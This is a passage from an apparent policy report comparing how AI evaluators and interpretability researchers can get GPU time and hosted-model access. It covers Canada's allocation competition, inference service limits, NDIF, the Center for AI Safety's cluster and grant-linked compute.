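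The Alliance's *RAC application guide* for the round that closed in November 2025 sets the minimum GPU request at 25 RGU-years. An RGU, or reference GPU unit, measures how much computing a GPU can do, so an hour on a new GPU counts for more than an hour on an old one. The Alliance's *Allocations and compute scheduling* compares each model with an A100 with 40 GB of memory, which is set at 4 RGUs. Speed at 32-bit arithmetic makes up 40% of the score, speed at 16-bit arithmetic 40%, and memory 20%.

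An H100 with 80 GB is 3.44 times as fast as the A100 at 32 bits and 3.17 times as fast at 16 bits, and has twice the memory. Its value is therefore 4 × (0.4 × 3.44 + 0.4 × 3.17 + 0.2 × 2), or 12.2 RGUs.

An RGU-year is one RGU in use for a year of 8,760 hours. An H100 counts as 12.2 RGUs, so the minimum of 25 RGU-years equals 2.05 H100s running all year, or about 17,950 GPU hours. On 40 GB A100s, the minimum is 6.25 GPUs running all year, or 54,750 GPU hours. Reading "25" as a number of GPUs overstates the H100 minimum by a factor of 12.

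The minimum applies separately to each computer. A team that needs 30 RGU-years cannot ask for 15 on one machine and 15 on another.

The choice of GPU can also decide whether a project qualifies. The mid-size study would use 16 H100s with 1,280 GB of memory, somewhat less than in the original example but still enough for the 800 GB model. Over 60 days, that is 32 RGU-years, which is above the minimum. Using 32 of the 40 GB A100s would provide the same memory but total only 21 RGU-years, too little to enter the competition. Interpretability work often needs memory more than speed, and the older A100s provide more memory per RGU, so a team that can manage without an award may be better off using them.

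### An award sets a priority

A Canadian award sets an average rate of use for the year rather than a fixed total of GPU hours. The batch scheduler raises the priority of a group's jobs when the group's recent use is below that rate and lowers it when recent use is above. A group can exceed its award when demand is low, but its later jobs will then wait longer.

Evaluation work can be spread over the year. A team with an award for the large campaign could run about 11 H100s all year instead of 64 for 65 days. The results would take longer, but this pace would not cause the scheduler to hold the jobs back.

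The interpretability study is harder to spread over a year. Its 23,040 GPU hours average fewer than three H100s, but the model needs all 16 at once. While the study ran, the group would be using six times its average rate, so its priority would fall while it still needed to keep the model loaded. The Alliance warns that groups that use their time in bursts are less likely to reach their full allocation.

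The review criteria are more favourable to evaluators. Research methods count for 70% of the score, and the guide tells reviewers to judge what the project will do and whether the request is appropriate, not why the research is important. A careful plan to run established tests on existing models should therefore not lose marks for lack of novelty, though it could under the UK's Gateway route. Applicants can also choose among ten review committees, one of which covers computer science and mathematics.

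### Below the minimum

A project that is too small for the competition can still use the machines. Under the Alliance's *Rapid Access Service*, any research group with an account can submit GPU jobs, which run when there is room. The service does not guarantee any amount of GPU time, and GPUs become scarcer before major conferences, which is when evaluators who want to publish there would be looking for them.

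The small evaluation would still suit this service. It needs 1,920 GPU hours, about a ninth of the competition's minimum on H100s, and can be split into many short jobs that use a few GPUs each, as the Alliance advises for groups without awards. On some machines, a job can also reserve a seventh of an H100, with about 10 GB of memory. That is enough for a model with 2 billion parameters, such as those that Qian and colleagues tested, and it counts as 1.7 RGUs instead of the 12.2 for a full H100.

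The capacity left for these jobs varies. The Alliance's *2023 Resource Allocations Competition Results* (2023) gives a target of 20%. In the 2025 competition, the Alliance awarded only 70% of its GPU capacity, which left the equivalent of about 475 H100s for these jobs. Large groups also compete for this capacity, because they can run extra jobs beyond their awards.

Three newer computers for AI research, TamIA, Killarney and Vulcan, are outside the competition. The University of Alberta's *PAICE Allocations and compute scheduling* explains that four tiers of users share time on them, starting with holders of prestigious AI chairs and affiliates of the national AI institutes, followed by other faculty in university AI programmes. According to the Alliance's description of Killarney, that computer is also open to researchers who apply AI methods in other fields.

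The technical rules differ between these machines. According to the Alliance's *Service Catalogue*, jobs on TamIA can run for up to 24 hours, must use whole nodes of four GPUs, and have no internet access. So an evaluation that sends its answers to a commercial model for grading could not run there in one step. Mila, the Montreal AI institute that helps run TamIA, says Killarney does allow internet access.

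### Sponsored users in Canada

Only faculty members at Canadian academic institutions can lead or co-lead an application. This category includes adjunct faculty and librarians but not postdoctoral researchers, who could lead a Gateway project in the UK or an ACCESS project in the US.

Canada has looser rules on who may use the time. The Alliance's *Access to Federation Resources and Services Policy* allows a project leader to sponsor "any individual" to assist with the research. The definition doesn't require that person to have an employer, so a professor could apparently sponsor the unaffiliated researcher, which neither Isambard-AI's project rules nor ACCESS would allow. The researcher would still depend on the professor's goodwill, and the work would have to be part of the professor's research.

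In certain circumstances, nonprofit researchers can apply for their own access through one of five regional organisations, which may charge for it. A research institute eligible for grants from the Canada Foundation for Innovation, a federal funder of research equipment, can get limited free access. The example charity, which no public funder recognises, would probably find sponsorship easier.

| Applicant | Small evaluation (1,920 GPU hours) | Mid-size interpretability study (23,040) | Large evaluation campaign (99,840) |
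|---|---|---|---|
| Lecturer in Switzerland | Swiss AI small grant | Swiss AI small grant | Uncertain: large call or CSCS National call |
| Nonprofit researcher in Switzerland | Partner only, without using Alps | Partner only, without using Alps | Partner only, without using Alps |
| Unaffiliated researcher in Switzerland | Not eligible | Not eligible | Not eligible |
| Lecturer in Canada | Rapid Access | Competition, if run on H100s | Competition |
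| Nonprofit researcher in Canada | Regional access or a professor's sponsorship | Regional access or a professor's sponsorship | A professor's award and sponsorship |
| Unaffiliated researcher in Canada | A professor's sponsorship | A professor's sponsorship | A professor's award and sponsorship |

Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) reports that the 2025 competition awarded 31% of the GPU time that applicants requested, so a project that qualifies may get much less than it requests. At that rate, the mid-size study would get about 7,100 GPU hours, enough to run its 16 GPUs for 19 days. The large campaign would get about 31,000, enough to run its 64 GPUs for 20 days. A strong application could do better than average, since the Alliance also considers the technical justification and evidence of earlier GPU use. Rapid Access is a good way to build that evidence.

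### Why programmes set minimums

The main argument for a minimum is that an application takes about as long to review whether it asks for a thousand GPU hours or a million. More than 100 academics volunteer as reviewers for the Canadian competition, which received 702 applications in 2025, and the Alliance says it sets minimums partly to control the number of applications. It valued an RGU-year at $1,167 in 2025, based on its own costs, so the smallest GPU request was worth about 29,000 Canadian dollars. Full peer review would be hard to justify for a request a tenth that size.

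A programme can also save reviewers' time by reviewing small requests less. CSCS gives its small projects only a technical check, and ACCESS does much the same in the US. Canada goes further and requires only an account for small projects. In all three cases, researchers whose requests fall below the threshold for full review can still get computing time. The time that review takes is therefore a poor reason to turn small projects away, since a programme can exempt them from peer review instead.

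A minimum in total hours is also a crude way to reserve a large machine for the work that needs it. A project could reach the CHRONOS minimum of a million GPU hours by running 114 GPUs, about 1% of Alps, for a year, even if those GPUs never worked together. A simulation that needs 5,000 GPUs at once for a day would use only 120,000 GPU hours, far below the minimum. CHRONOS compensates for this by asking for highly parallel work and checking the code. Frontier's queue rules select for such work more directly, because they favour jobs that use thousands of nodes at once.

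Minimums may also lead applicants to ask for more than they need. A team that needs 15,000 H100 hours and wants guaranteed priority in Canada has a reason to ask for 18,000. The Alliance reports that applicants usually request too much GPU time and leave some unused, but it attributes this to the difficulty of estimating. Applicants also did this before the Alliance raised the minimum.

One of the Alliance's principles in the 2025 competition was that the amount of computing a project needs is a poor indicator of the quality of its results. If that is right, a minimum request size can reduce the work of running the competition, but it cannot select better research.

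### What happened when Canada raised its minimum

| Competition | Minimum for ordinary processors | Minimum for GPUs | Applications | Share of requested GPU time awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50 core-years | 10 GPU-years | 707 | 20% |
| 2024 | 200 core-years | 25 RGU-years | 670 | 21% |
| 2025 | 200 core-years | 25 RGU-years | 702 | 31% |

The Alliance's *2024 Resource Allocations Competition Results* (2024) reports 77 fewer applications than the year before and attributes the fall mainly to the higher minimum. Its table, however, lists 707 applications in 2023 and 670 in 2024, a fall of 37, or 5%. The 2025 report also gives 37, so 77 is almost certainly a typing error.

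Even that small fall may not be entirely due to the minimum. Applications had already fallen from 716 to 707 the year before, after years of rapid growth. In 2025 they rose by 32, almost back to the 2023 level, although the minimum hadn't changed. New machines had tripled the GPU capacity by then and may have attracted more applicants, so the rise doesn't show that the minimum had stopped working. The figures suggest that any reduction in reviewers' work was modest and that growing demand soon offset most of it.

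The Alliance quadrupled the minimum for ordinary processors. It changed the unit for GPUs at the same time, and the GPU minimum stayed almost the same. In 2024, the Alliance counted its GPU capacity as both 2,416 GPU-years and 6,164 RGU-years, so an average GPU was worth about 2.55 RGUs. The old minimum of 10 average GPUs was therefore worth 25.5 RGU-years, slightly more than the new one.

The change raised the minimum for users of the oldest model, the P100, from 10 GPUs to as many as 25, but lowered it from 10 to 6.25 for users of the 40 GB A100, then the best GPU on the national machines. Most of the applicants it excluded were therefore probably running non-AI work on ordinary processors, so the Canadian figures are weak evidence of how a higher minimum would affect AI research.

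They also give little support to the idea that minimums leave more GPU time for the projects that remain. The share of requested GPU-years awarded rose only from 20.5% to 21.6% in 2024, and the total awarded fell. The share rose more in 2025, when awards grew by a factor of 2.7 on the new machines while requests nearly doubled. University of Alberta's *RAC Annual Reports* links to the 2026 results, which applicants can check before deciding how much to request.

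The change of unit may matter more in the long run than the increase. Because the Canadian minimum is in RGU-years, it represents the same amount of computing on any machine and takes fewer hours on faster GPUs. CSCS and EuroHPC set their minimums in hours, so a project has to do more computing to reach them each time they install faster GPUs. An evaluation that qualifies on today's machine could be too small for the next one.

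## Limits on inference, and public machines that host models for researchers

A project with an allocation of computing time may still be unable to run a trained model in the way its research requires. An inference limit is any rule or technical setting that restricts running trained models on a shared machine. The UK, US, EU, Swiss and Canadian rules covered so far do not explicitly ban inference, though an individual call could. Most inference limits are side effects of rules that suit training runs and simulations.

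### Four kinds of limit

Programme scope is the hardest limit to judge in advance. CHRONOS in Switzerland asks for highly parallel simulations, and EuroHPC's Benchmark Access exists to prepare users for larger applications. An evaluation made up of thousands of small, separate jobs fits neither description well. A machine's own guidelines can also restrict the work it suits. LRZ, a supercomputing centre near Munich, says in its *Usage Policies* that its AI systems are "not primarily intended for development, prototyping, or debugging" and asks users to test their programs elsewhere where possible. This is no problem for an evaluation with finished code, but interpretability research involves a lot of prototyping, and much of it would have to fit into the single-GPU and interactive sessions that LRZ recommends for such work.

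Job time limits prevent a project from continuously running a model server, a program that holds a model in GPU memory and answers requests as they arrive. BriCS's *Frequently Asked Questions* rules out exceptions for individual teams to Isambard-AI's 24-hour limit, because BriCS agreed the limit with the bodies that award the time. The 60-day interpretability study would therefore need at least 60 jobs. Reloading the model 60 times, at 15 minutes each time on 16 GPUs, would use 240 GPU hours, about 1% of the study's total. Queueing is the bigger problem, since BriCS describes even the scheduler's predicted start times as a rough hint.

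Restrictions on outside connections mainly affect evaluations that use a second model to grade the first one's answers. The University of Queensland does not permit commercial services that run elsewhere, such as Claude and ChatGPT, on its supercomputer Bunya. It does provide software for running models on the machine itself, so an evaluator could use an open-weight model as the grader. But changing the grader can change the scores, so anyone who needs results comparable with earlier ones would have to copy the answers to another computer and grade them there. The problem is milder on Isambard-AI, where users share an internet address and therefore share Hugging Face's limit on anonymous traffic from that address. Logging in to a personal Hugging Face account avoids the shared limit.

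The fourth kind, a cap on simultaneous requests, applies where a public service runs the model and researchers send it questions. The National Research Platform, a US network of shared computers, caps each user at 2 to 16 simultaneous requests, depending on the model.

### One copy for many users

A batch machine loads a separate copy of the model for each job, while a continuous service keeps one copy loaded and uses it to answer requests from many people.

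Suppose ten teams study the same 400-billion-parameter model. Each team's experiments use it 5% of the time, and the researchers spend the rest reading results and writing code. With separate copies, the teams would reserve 160 GPUs and leave them idle 95% of the time. One shared copy on 16 GPUs could serve all ten teams and would be busy about half the time. Over 60 days, sharing would cut the GPU hours reserved from 230,400 to 23,040.

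This saving comes from idle time, so it shrinks as users become more active. Ten teams that each kept a model fully occupied would need several copies, and output does not rise in full proportion to the number of copies. In *FIRST*, Tanikanti, Côté and colleagues (2025) tested a model with 70 billion parameters under maximum load. Four copies produced only 2.88 times as much text as one, because the software that distributed the requests could not keep up.

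Users of a shared copy of a model also avoid waiting for it to load. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared reserved processors with a shared service that already had the models in memory, using models with between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. Loading time rose almost in proportion to model size on the reserved processors and was negligible on the shared service. Sending experiments over the internet added a roughly constant delay, so the shared service was faster overall for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

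Supercomputing centres could offer both batch jobs and continuous services. Garcia Lopez and colleagues describe three designs for the EU's AI Factories. A centre could put a simple web page in front of its batch scheduler, which they think would not work well for inference. It could buy separate hardware for continuous services, but then batch jobs and services could not use each other's idle GPUs. They prefer a third design, in which a batch scheduler and a cloud system share a pool of GPUs and can use each other's idle ones.

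### Argonne's inference endpoints

Argonne National Laboratory, a Department of Energy lab near Chicago, has hosted open-weight models for researchers since July 2024. Its supercomputing centre, ALCF, built the service on Sophia, a batch machine. Researchers send requests to an endpoint, an internet address that accepts the same format as OpenAI's API, so evaluation code written for a commercial service needs few changes.

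ALCF's documentation lists four states for a model. A live model is in memory and answers immediately. A starting model has a server and is loading. A queued model is waiting for a server. An offline model loads only after somebody sends a request, and the first answer may take 10 to 15 minutes. ALCF reserves ten Sophia servers for the service. Five keep popular models live, and the other five rotate through the rest of the catalogue. A rotating model stays in memory for up to 24 hours, but the service removes it after two hours without use.

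Smaller models can share a server. In an example from Tanikanti and colleagues, a model with 70 billion parameters uses six of a server's eight GPUs, and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters use the other two. When someone requests an offline model, the service submits a job to Sophia's ordinary batch scheduler. Argonne's service is evidence that a centre can run continuous inference on a batch machine if it reserves some servers for it.

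The service answered 8.7 million requests from 76 users in its first ten months. More than half of them came in 49 batches, which are files of requests that the service processes together. A file can hold up to 150,000 requests, far more than the 9,600 runs per model in the mathematics test of 20 models. In a sample result in ALCF's documentation, a batch of 100,000 requests finished in under eight hours.

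Tanikanti and colleagues also describe an evaluation in which researchers used the service to compare 15 models on scientific vocabulary, with more than 50,000 requests. They report that switching models without setting up a new server cut the total time by 40%. They built the service and don't describe the manual set-up they compared it with, but a saving of this kind is plausible when a test covers many models briefly.

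Each answer takes longer to arrive than it would from a private server. With one request arriving every second, the median answer took 9.2 seconds through Argonne's service and 3.0 seconds directly from the same model. Under maximum load, the service completed more requests per second than direct access did. Throughput matters much more than delay to an evaluator with thousands of independent questions.

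Access is narrower than for the National Science Foundation's programmes. According to ALCF's *AI Inference*, the service is open only to people with Argonne or ALCF accounts, and to staff of other Department of Energy laboratories on request. Running batches also requires an active ALCF allocation. *ALCF Inference Service* (Salim, 2026) notes that the login system already works with more than 1,100 identity providers, so ALCF could admit many more researchers without building new login software, though it would need more capacity to serve them. Salim's hardware list includes Tara, a machine with 2,688 GPUs in 672 servers of the same kind as Isambard-AI's, but in July 2026 ALCF still described it as a future addition.

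### The National Research Platform's request caps

The National Research Platform (NRP), supported by the National Science Foundation, pools computers from many US institutions. It hosts a changing selection of open-weight models that researchers can use for free. The NRP's *Fair Use Policy* sets the caps in the table below. The last two columns show how long 10,000 agent tasks would take if each task takes half an hour. The San Diego Supercomputer Center and Internet2, a nonprofit network provider, contributed GPUs to the service, so their users get double the normal cap.

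| Simultaneous requests | Models | Time for 10,000 tasks | Time with a double cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Kimi | 104 days | 52 days |
| 4 | GLM-4.7, MiniMax-M2 | 52 days | 26 days |
| 8 | Small Qwen3, Gemma, small Gemma, OLMo | 26 days | 13 days |
| 16 | Qwen3, gpt-oss | 13 days | 6.5 days |

The tasks take 5,000 hours in total, which comes to 2,500 hours (about 104 days) with two running at a time, or 312.5 hours (13 days) with 16. This assumes that every task keeps a request open for its full half hour. An agent spends part of that time running tools, and another task could use the slot during those pauses, so careful scheduling would shorten the wait.

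Short questions are much less of a problem. At 30 seconds each, 10,000 questions would take less than two days, even with only two running at a time. UW–Madison's *National Research Platform (NRP)*, a guide for the university's researchers, explains that the cap applies only to requests open at once. NRP has published no limit on requests per minute or text per day.

A second rule can tighten the caps for agents. A model's context window is the most text it can handle at once, measured in tokens. According to the guide, any request that fills at least 35% of the window must run alone; otherwise, a user's open requests must together stay below 35%. Kimi's window is 262,000 tokens, so an agent with a history of more than about 92,000 tokens would have to run one task at a time. For Qwen3, 16 simultaneous requests could average only about 22,000 tokens each, which long agent tasks can easily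 exceed.

Caps like these keep one user from slowing everyone else down, and two requests at a time is still useful for a model as large as Kimi, which the guide lists at a trillion parameters. Even in 4-bit form, the weights would take 500 GB, more than the memory of a whole Isambard-AI node. In the version of the policy that set these caps, NRP did not yet enforce them automatically but planned to. Researchers with a deadline can arrange a higher cap in advance.

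NRP also suggests that heavy users run their own copy of a model on its GPUs. This helps with small models, but the UW–Madison guide lists several obstacles for large ones. Interactive sessions end after six hours and can use at most two GPUs. Long-running services need special arrangements to use GPUs. Users start with no quota for A100s, the most powerful GPUs in the guide's list, and have to request access.

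Some services have no usage caps. Clemson University's *Introducing the RCD LLM Service* (2026) announces a free service for the university's own users that relies on fair-share scheduling instead. This suits evaluators because they can use idle capacity overnight. Jetstream2's *Inference Service Overview* describes an "unlimited-use API" that uses no ACCESS credits. In October 2026, the service offered four models on six H100 GPUs. Each server could handle hundreds of simultaneous requests, though responses slowed when the service was busy.

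Stored answers can also affect studies that ask a model the same question repeatedly. The UW–Madison guide says NRP returns a saved answer when it receives an identical question. If so, 80 attempts at one question could produce one answer and 79 copies of it, which would make an unreliable model look consistent. The guide explains how to add a secret code that keeps a user's stored answers separate from other people's. Changing the code for each attempt should also keep the attempts independent, and a short test before the main run would confirm this.

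### What text endpoints leave out

The services at Argonne, NRP and Jetstream2 return text or, in some cases, embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage). These outputs are enough for most evaluations but not for most interpretability research.

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) examines how much access different kinds of research need. It classifies the ways a researcher can interact with a model, reports how often published safety papers used each one, and draws on interviews with AI researchers. The table compares its five categories with what public services offer.

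| Category of access | What the researcher does | Text endpoints | National Deep Inference Fabric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Sends questions and collects answers | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further | No | Some methods |
| Inspecting | Reads parameters, activations or gradients | No | Activations and gradients |
| Modifying | Changes parameters or activations | No | Yes, temporarily |
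| Background information | Studies training data, earlier versions and related models | Depends on the developer | Depends on the developer |

Bucknall and Trager found that basic sampling was sufficient for many evaluations at the time, though evaluators would often prefer to fine-tune the model first. A model that refuses to answer dangerous questions may still have the knowledge, and further training can reveal it. Interpretability was among the areas that required the most access, because researchers often need to both inspect and modify the model's internals. The interviewees agreed that mature interpretability methods would be very valuable for evaluation but disagreed about whether the field could develop them. If it does, evaluation and interpretability will become less distinct, and text endpoints will be less useful even to evaluators.

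Limited access also affected which questions people studied. Some researchers had dropped projects on behaviour that appears only in the most capable models. Others could observe a model's behaviour but not explain it, because they knew too little about how the developer had built or trained the model. Credits from AI companies pay for text access to closed models, so they would not solve this second problem.

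Text services do not return activations, partly because of their software. vLLM, which runs the models on Sophia and Jetstream2, is designed to answer many users quickly and does not let them inspect or change the computation. Security is another reason. Argonne's service runs only functions its administrators have registered in advance. This protects the machine from malicious code but excludes experiments a researcher has just written. A public service for interpretability has to accept new experiments from strangers without giving them control of the machine.

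### How an experiment runs on the National Deep Inference Fabric

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a free service that does this for open-weight models. Northeastern University developed it with the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois, and the National Science Foundation funds it. Researchers use it through NNsight, a free software library. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe how an experiment travels from the researcher's computer to the model and back:

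1. The researcher writes a program in Python, the usual language for AI research. NNsight loads an outline of the model's structure without its parameters, so an ordinary laptop is enough.
2. Inside a marked block of the program, NNsight records the researcher's instructions instead of carrying them out. The record, called an intervention graph, specifies which values to read from the model, what to calculate from them, and which values to write back. The researcher also marks the results to keep.
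3. At the end of the block, NNsight converts the graph into a standard data format and sends it to NDIF.
4. NDIF forwards the graph to the GPUs that hold the requested model. A very large model occupies several groups of GPUs, each with part of the parameters, and every group receives the full graph.
5. The model starts processing the researcher's text. When it reaches a point named in the graph, the software reads or replaces the activations there, and the model continues with the new values.
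6. NDIF stores the marked results and notifies the researcher's computer, which downloads them. The program then continues as if the model had run on the laptop.

In the experiment that made a model produce "lie" instead of "truth", the graph would contain the instruction to set three values in one layer to 10. A researcher can run the same program on a small model locally and on a large one remotely by changing the model's name and one setting. This lets researchers find mistakes on the small model before using the shared machine.

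The graph must follow the order of the model's computation. An experiment cannot use a value from layer 20 to change layer 10 in the same run, because layer 10 has already finished. It can save the value and use it in a second run.

NDIF also saves time by performing calculations on the machine that hosts the model. In activation patching, a common interpretability method, the researcher copies activations from one run into another to find out which of them affect the answer. NDIF can measure the effect there and return a single number. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared it with Petals, a system that spreads a model across volunteers' computers. The two were about equally fast at ordinary inference, but Petals was much slower at patching because it had to send the activations to the researcher's computer and back.

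Each user sends a graph of operations rather than a program with full control of the server, so many people can safely share one copy of a model. Changes last only for the run that requested them and do not affect other users. Anthropic's earlier internal system, Garçon, was more flexible because it let researchers run any code they liked, but each researcher needed a separate copy of the model.

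### NDIF's models and users

NDIF's *Get Started* lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 and versions of DeepSeek-R1 among the hosted models, and a status page shows the current selection. A team can use the different Llama sizes to check whether a mechanism it found in the 8-billion-parameter model also exists in a larger one before applying for supercomputer time.

As of late 2026, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 are old and much smaller than the largest open-weight models. This matters less for research on how language models work in general than for research on how a new model behaves. NDIF cannot offer closed models such as Claude because it needs access to their parameters.

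Eligibility is unusually broad. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service is open to educational and research users who have an account and either a US affiliation or a US collaborator. The document lists no minimum request, award period or fixed quota. Users can submit tasks that last a fraction of a second, and those who don't write code can run experiments in a browser. NNsight and NDIF's code are both free, so people outside the United States can use NNsight on their own hardware, and other institutions can set up their own version of the service.

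The researcher running the mid-size interpretability study could use NDIF instead of applying for 23,040 GPU hours. NDIF's developers ran a pilot with the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which is almost exactly the size of the model in the example. The researcher would not need to reserve 16 GPUs or restart the model every day. However, a shared service cannot guarantee as much capacity as an allocation. Experiments that record activations for millions of sentences would compete with other users' work and produce a lot of data to store or download, so a team planning them should ask NDIF first.

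The table shows how the example applicants fare in the United States.

| Service | University lecturer | Nonprofit researcher | Unaffiliated researcher | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argonne | With an ALCF account | With an ALCF account | Unlikely | Evaluation, including large batches for holders of an allocation |
| NRP | If the university belongs to InCommon | Only if the charity belongs to InCommon | Not eligible | Small evaluations and short questions |
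| Jetstream2 | With an ACCESS account | With an ACCESS account | Not eligible | Evaluation of the few hosted models |
| NDIF | Eligible | Eligible | Eligible with a US collaborator | Interpretability |

The InCommon network lets people use research services with their university login. Jetstream2 requires only an ACCESS account, not a project, but ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* requires a current email address from an organisation. NDIF's collaborator rule is the most helpful of these for an unaffiliated researcher, because it requires only someone to work with, whereas ACCESS would require an official appointment.

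Hosted models suit the large evaluation campaign less well because it needs 64 GPUs, more than ten times the number behind Jetstream2's whole service. A team could run a pilot on a hosted model and use the results to help justify an application for time on a larger machine.

### A proposal for NAIRR to host models

In June 2022, while a government task force was designing NAIRR, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, sent it *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. Heim and Anderljung (2022) recommended that NAIRR host large pre-trained models behind an API that would support interpretability and fine-tuning as well as text. Researchers could use their NAIRR compute budgets to access these models or models that other organisations hosted.

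They argued mainly that academics could afford to study leading language models, even though they could not afford to train them. They estimated that Google had spent between $9 million and $23 million on training PaLM, then a leading model, while a well-known study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 had probably needed less than $100 of computing. They assumed that the study used 10,000 questions and 10,000 answers of about 20 tokens each, or 400,000 tokens, which would cost $24 at OpenAI's price of $0.06 per 1,000 tokens. Agent evaluations have since made some research far more expensive, though still much cheaper than training a leading model.

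Heim and Anderljung expected that getting models from private companies would be the hardest part. They suggested paying the companies, improving security, and appealing to the companies' reputations, since the public is more likely to trust safety claims that outsiders have checked. NAIRR could start with models that academics had trained on its machines, then use that experience to persuade companies. They also proposed stricter review of projects that receive more computing time, because larger training runs can produce more capable and more dangerous models.

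NAIRR now does part of this, since its projects can request tokens for companies' hosted models. NDIF provides the access to activations, but only for open-weight models and outside NAIRR's allocation system. Heim and Anderljung had predicted that companies would become less willing to let people download their models. Many companies did, but Meta, Mistral and Moonshot AI have released very large ones. If the licences allow it, a national service could host these without persuading each developer to cooperate. This part of the proposal is therefore easier to carry out than it looked in 2022.

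### Misuse, cost and the choice of models

People could use a public service to write propaganda or plan crimes. Hosting open-weight models adds less risk than hosting closed ones, because a determined user can already download an open-weight model and rent GPUs. Heim and Anderljung proposed giving researchers easy access to most models, requiring an application for the dangerous ones, restricting some questions and changes to the models, and monitoring for suspicious use. Monitoring can cause trouble for safety researchers, so a service that accepts tests of dangerous behaviour would need to record planned tests in advance to keep its staff from mistaking an evaluator for a criminal.

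Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that access to a model's internals could also help people find and exploit weaknesses. Bucknall and Trager recommend that companies offer deeper access at least to trusted researchers with relevant projects, and protect the service with strong security. NDIF's developers reply that NNsight lets researchers change how a model runs without having a copy of it. A company could therefore run NNsight on its own machines and keep the parameters to itself, but it would have to agree to do so.

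Keeping models in memory costs money even when nobody uses them. Jetstream2's six H100s provide 52,560 GPU hours a year, worth about $131,000 at $2.50 per GPU hour, before the cost of staff. That is modest for a national service and would pay for only two mid-size interpretability studies on reserved GPUs. Larger models cost more, and a service with few users could waste most of its capacity. Argonne reduces the waste by removing idle models, while NRP's approach is to spread the cost over many users. NRP's Würthwein estimates that a service for a million students would cost no more than $10 per student per year, according to Government Technology. Serving researchers would cost more per person, because long agent tasks need much more computing than students' everyday questions.

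The choice of models is the most serious limitation for evaluators. In December 2025, ALCF's documentation listed several models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Salim's list from August 2026 includes no Qwen models and no general-purpose models from other Chinese developers, so researchers could not compare American and Chinese models there. Jetstream2 has replaced models frequently and removed Llama 3.3 less than six months after adding it, so a team could lose access to a model partway through studying it.

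This is why Bucknall and Trager include stable versions among their main recommendations. NRP partly follows this recommendation. National Research Platform's *NRP-Managed LLMs* recommends gpt-oss for reproducible research and describes it as a model with long-term support. Other NRP models have short names such as "kimi" that do not identify the exact version, so evaluators need to record the version and date of each test. Jetstream2 helps other researchers repeat a test by publishing when it added and removed models, and the numerical precision of three of the four models it offered in October 2026.

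ALCF also accepts requests for new models and private deployments, and NRP lets users run their own models. Neither option guarantees hosting for an unusual model, such as a half-trained checkpoint that interests one research group. Shared hosting saves the most when many people want the same model, so researchers who study unusual models will still need their own allocations. A service could meet some of this demand by loading less popular models on a published timetable, such as one week a month. The planned UK inference machine could do the same if its software also gives researchers access to activations.

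## Compute set aside for safety researchers, and credits from AI companies

Funders have set aside GPUs for some safety researchers, who don't have to compete with physicists and startups for them. The researchers can use a reserved GPU to examine the internals of any open-weight model that fits on it. AI companies instead offer outsiders free API credits. Researchers can use these to prompt closed models that aren't on any public machine, but they get back only text.

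### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit in San Francisco, lends GPUs for free to outside researchers working on machine learning safety. CAIS's documentation lists 32 servers, each with eight 80 GB A100s, for a total of 256 GPUs. If the cluster ran nonstop for a year, it would provide 2.2 million GPU hours, enough for 22 large evaluation campaigns. Isambard-AI has about 21 times as many GPUs, and they are newer and faster.

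CAIS approves each project in advance and then sets no limit on the GPUs or GPU hours it uses. Applicants request a period of time rather than an amount of computing. Access lasts until one of three yearly reviews, in February, June and October, and a project can run for two of the four-month periods between reviews before it needs an extension. The project lead can add four collaborators without further approval. People in training programmes and other early-career researchers usually get access to only some of the servers.

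The batch scheduler rations access by giving lower priority to jobs that need many GPUs and to groups that have recently used more than their share. The large campaign would occupy a quarter of the cluster, so it would probably take much longer than 65 days, although the team could split it into many small jobs.

The mid-size interpretability study suits the cluster well. Two servers have 1,280 GB of memory, enough for the 800 GB model and its activations. Jobs can run for 48 hours, twice as long as on Isambard-AI, and CAIS staff can approve longer ones. The model is too big for a user's default 500 GB of storage, but CAIS keeps a shared library of popular open-weight models that doesn't count towards the limit.

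CAIS accepts only safety research. It excludes work that improves a model's general capabilities, such as reasoning, even if the model becomes safer as a result. Most safety evaluations should qualify because they measure capabilities rather than improve them. A study of deception in chatbots would easily qualify. CAIS is especially interested in transparency and in how models withstand attacks.

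CAIS states on its application form that the cluster is not accepting applications and that, given limited capacity, the form is "primarily for professors". By 2025, CAIS was taking new outside applications only from researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. In autumn 2026, CAIS still featured the cluster on its home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, but announced no wider eligibility there. Researchers without such a grant therefore probably can't apply.

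Under this rule, CAIS doesn't have to vet applicants it doesn't know, because another funder has already reviewed them. But someone who needs $4,800 of computing for the small evaluation must first win a research grant that could be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

### Compute that comes with a grant

The latest call for AI safety proposals from Schmidt Sciences closed on 17 May 2026. It offered up to $1 million for smaller projects and from $1 million to more than $5 million for larger ones, over one to three years. Applicants could request money for computing or time on the funder's own machines, and API credits were also available. At $2.50 per GPU hour, $1 million would pay for the large campaign four times over.

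Schmidt Sciences warned in its call that benchmark proposals were uncompetitive without a credible argument that the test measures what it is supposed to measure and predicts how models will behave. A proposal for routine evaluation, such as running standard tests on four models, would probably be rejected. A study like Qian and colleagues', which examined whether reasonable test set-ups give the same ranking, would have a better chance.

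Nonprofit research organisations and individual researchers were eligible. But the call described applicants as working "across universities, national laboratories, institutes, and nonprofit research organizations", so it is unclear whether an unaffiliated researcher qualified.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has also offered computing with grants. AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round of its international fund, launched in 2025, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and could include cloud computing and API credits. According to AISI's *How to apply*, researchers at any university, startup, nonprofit or "independent team" anywhere could apply. AISI also listed "independent researcher" as a possible status when explaining how it would decide each project's support. None of the national allocation programmes accepts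 unaffiliated researchers as project leads.

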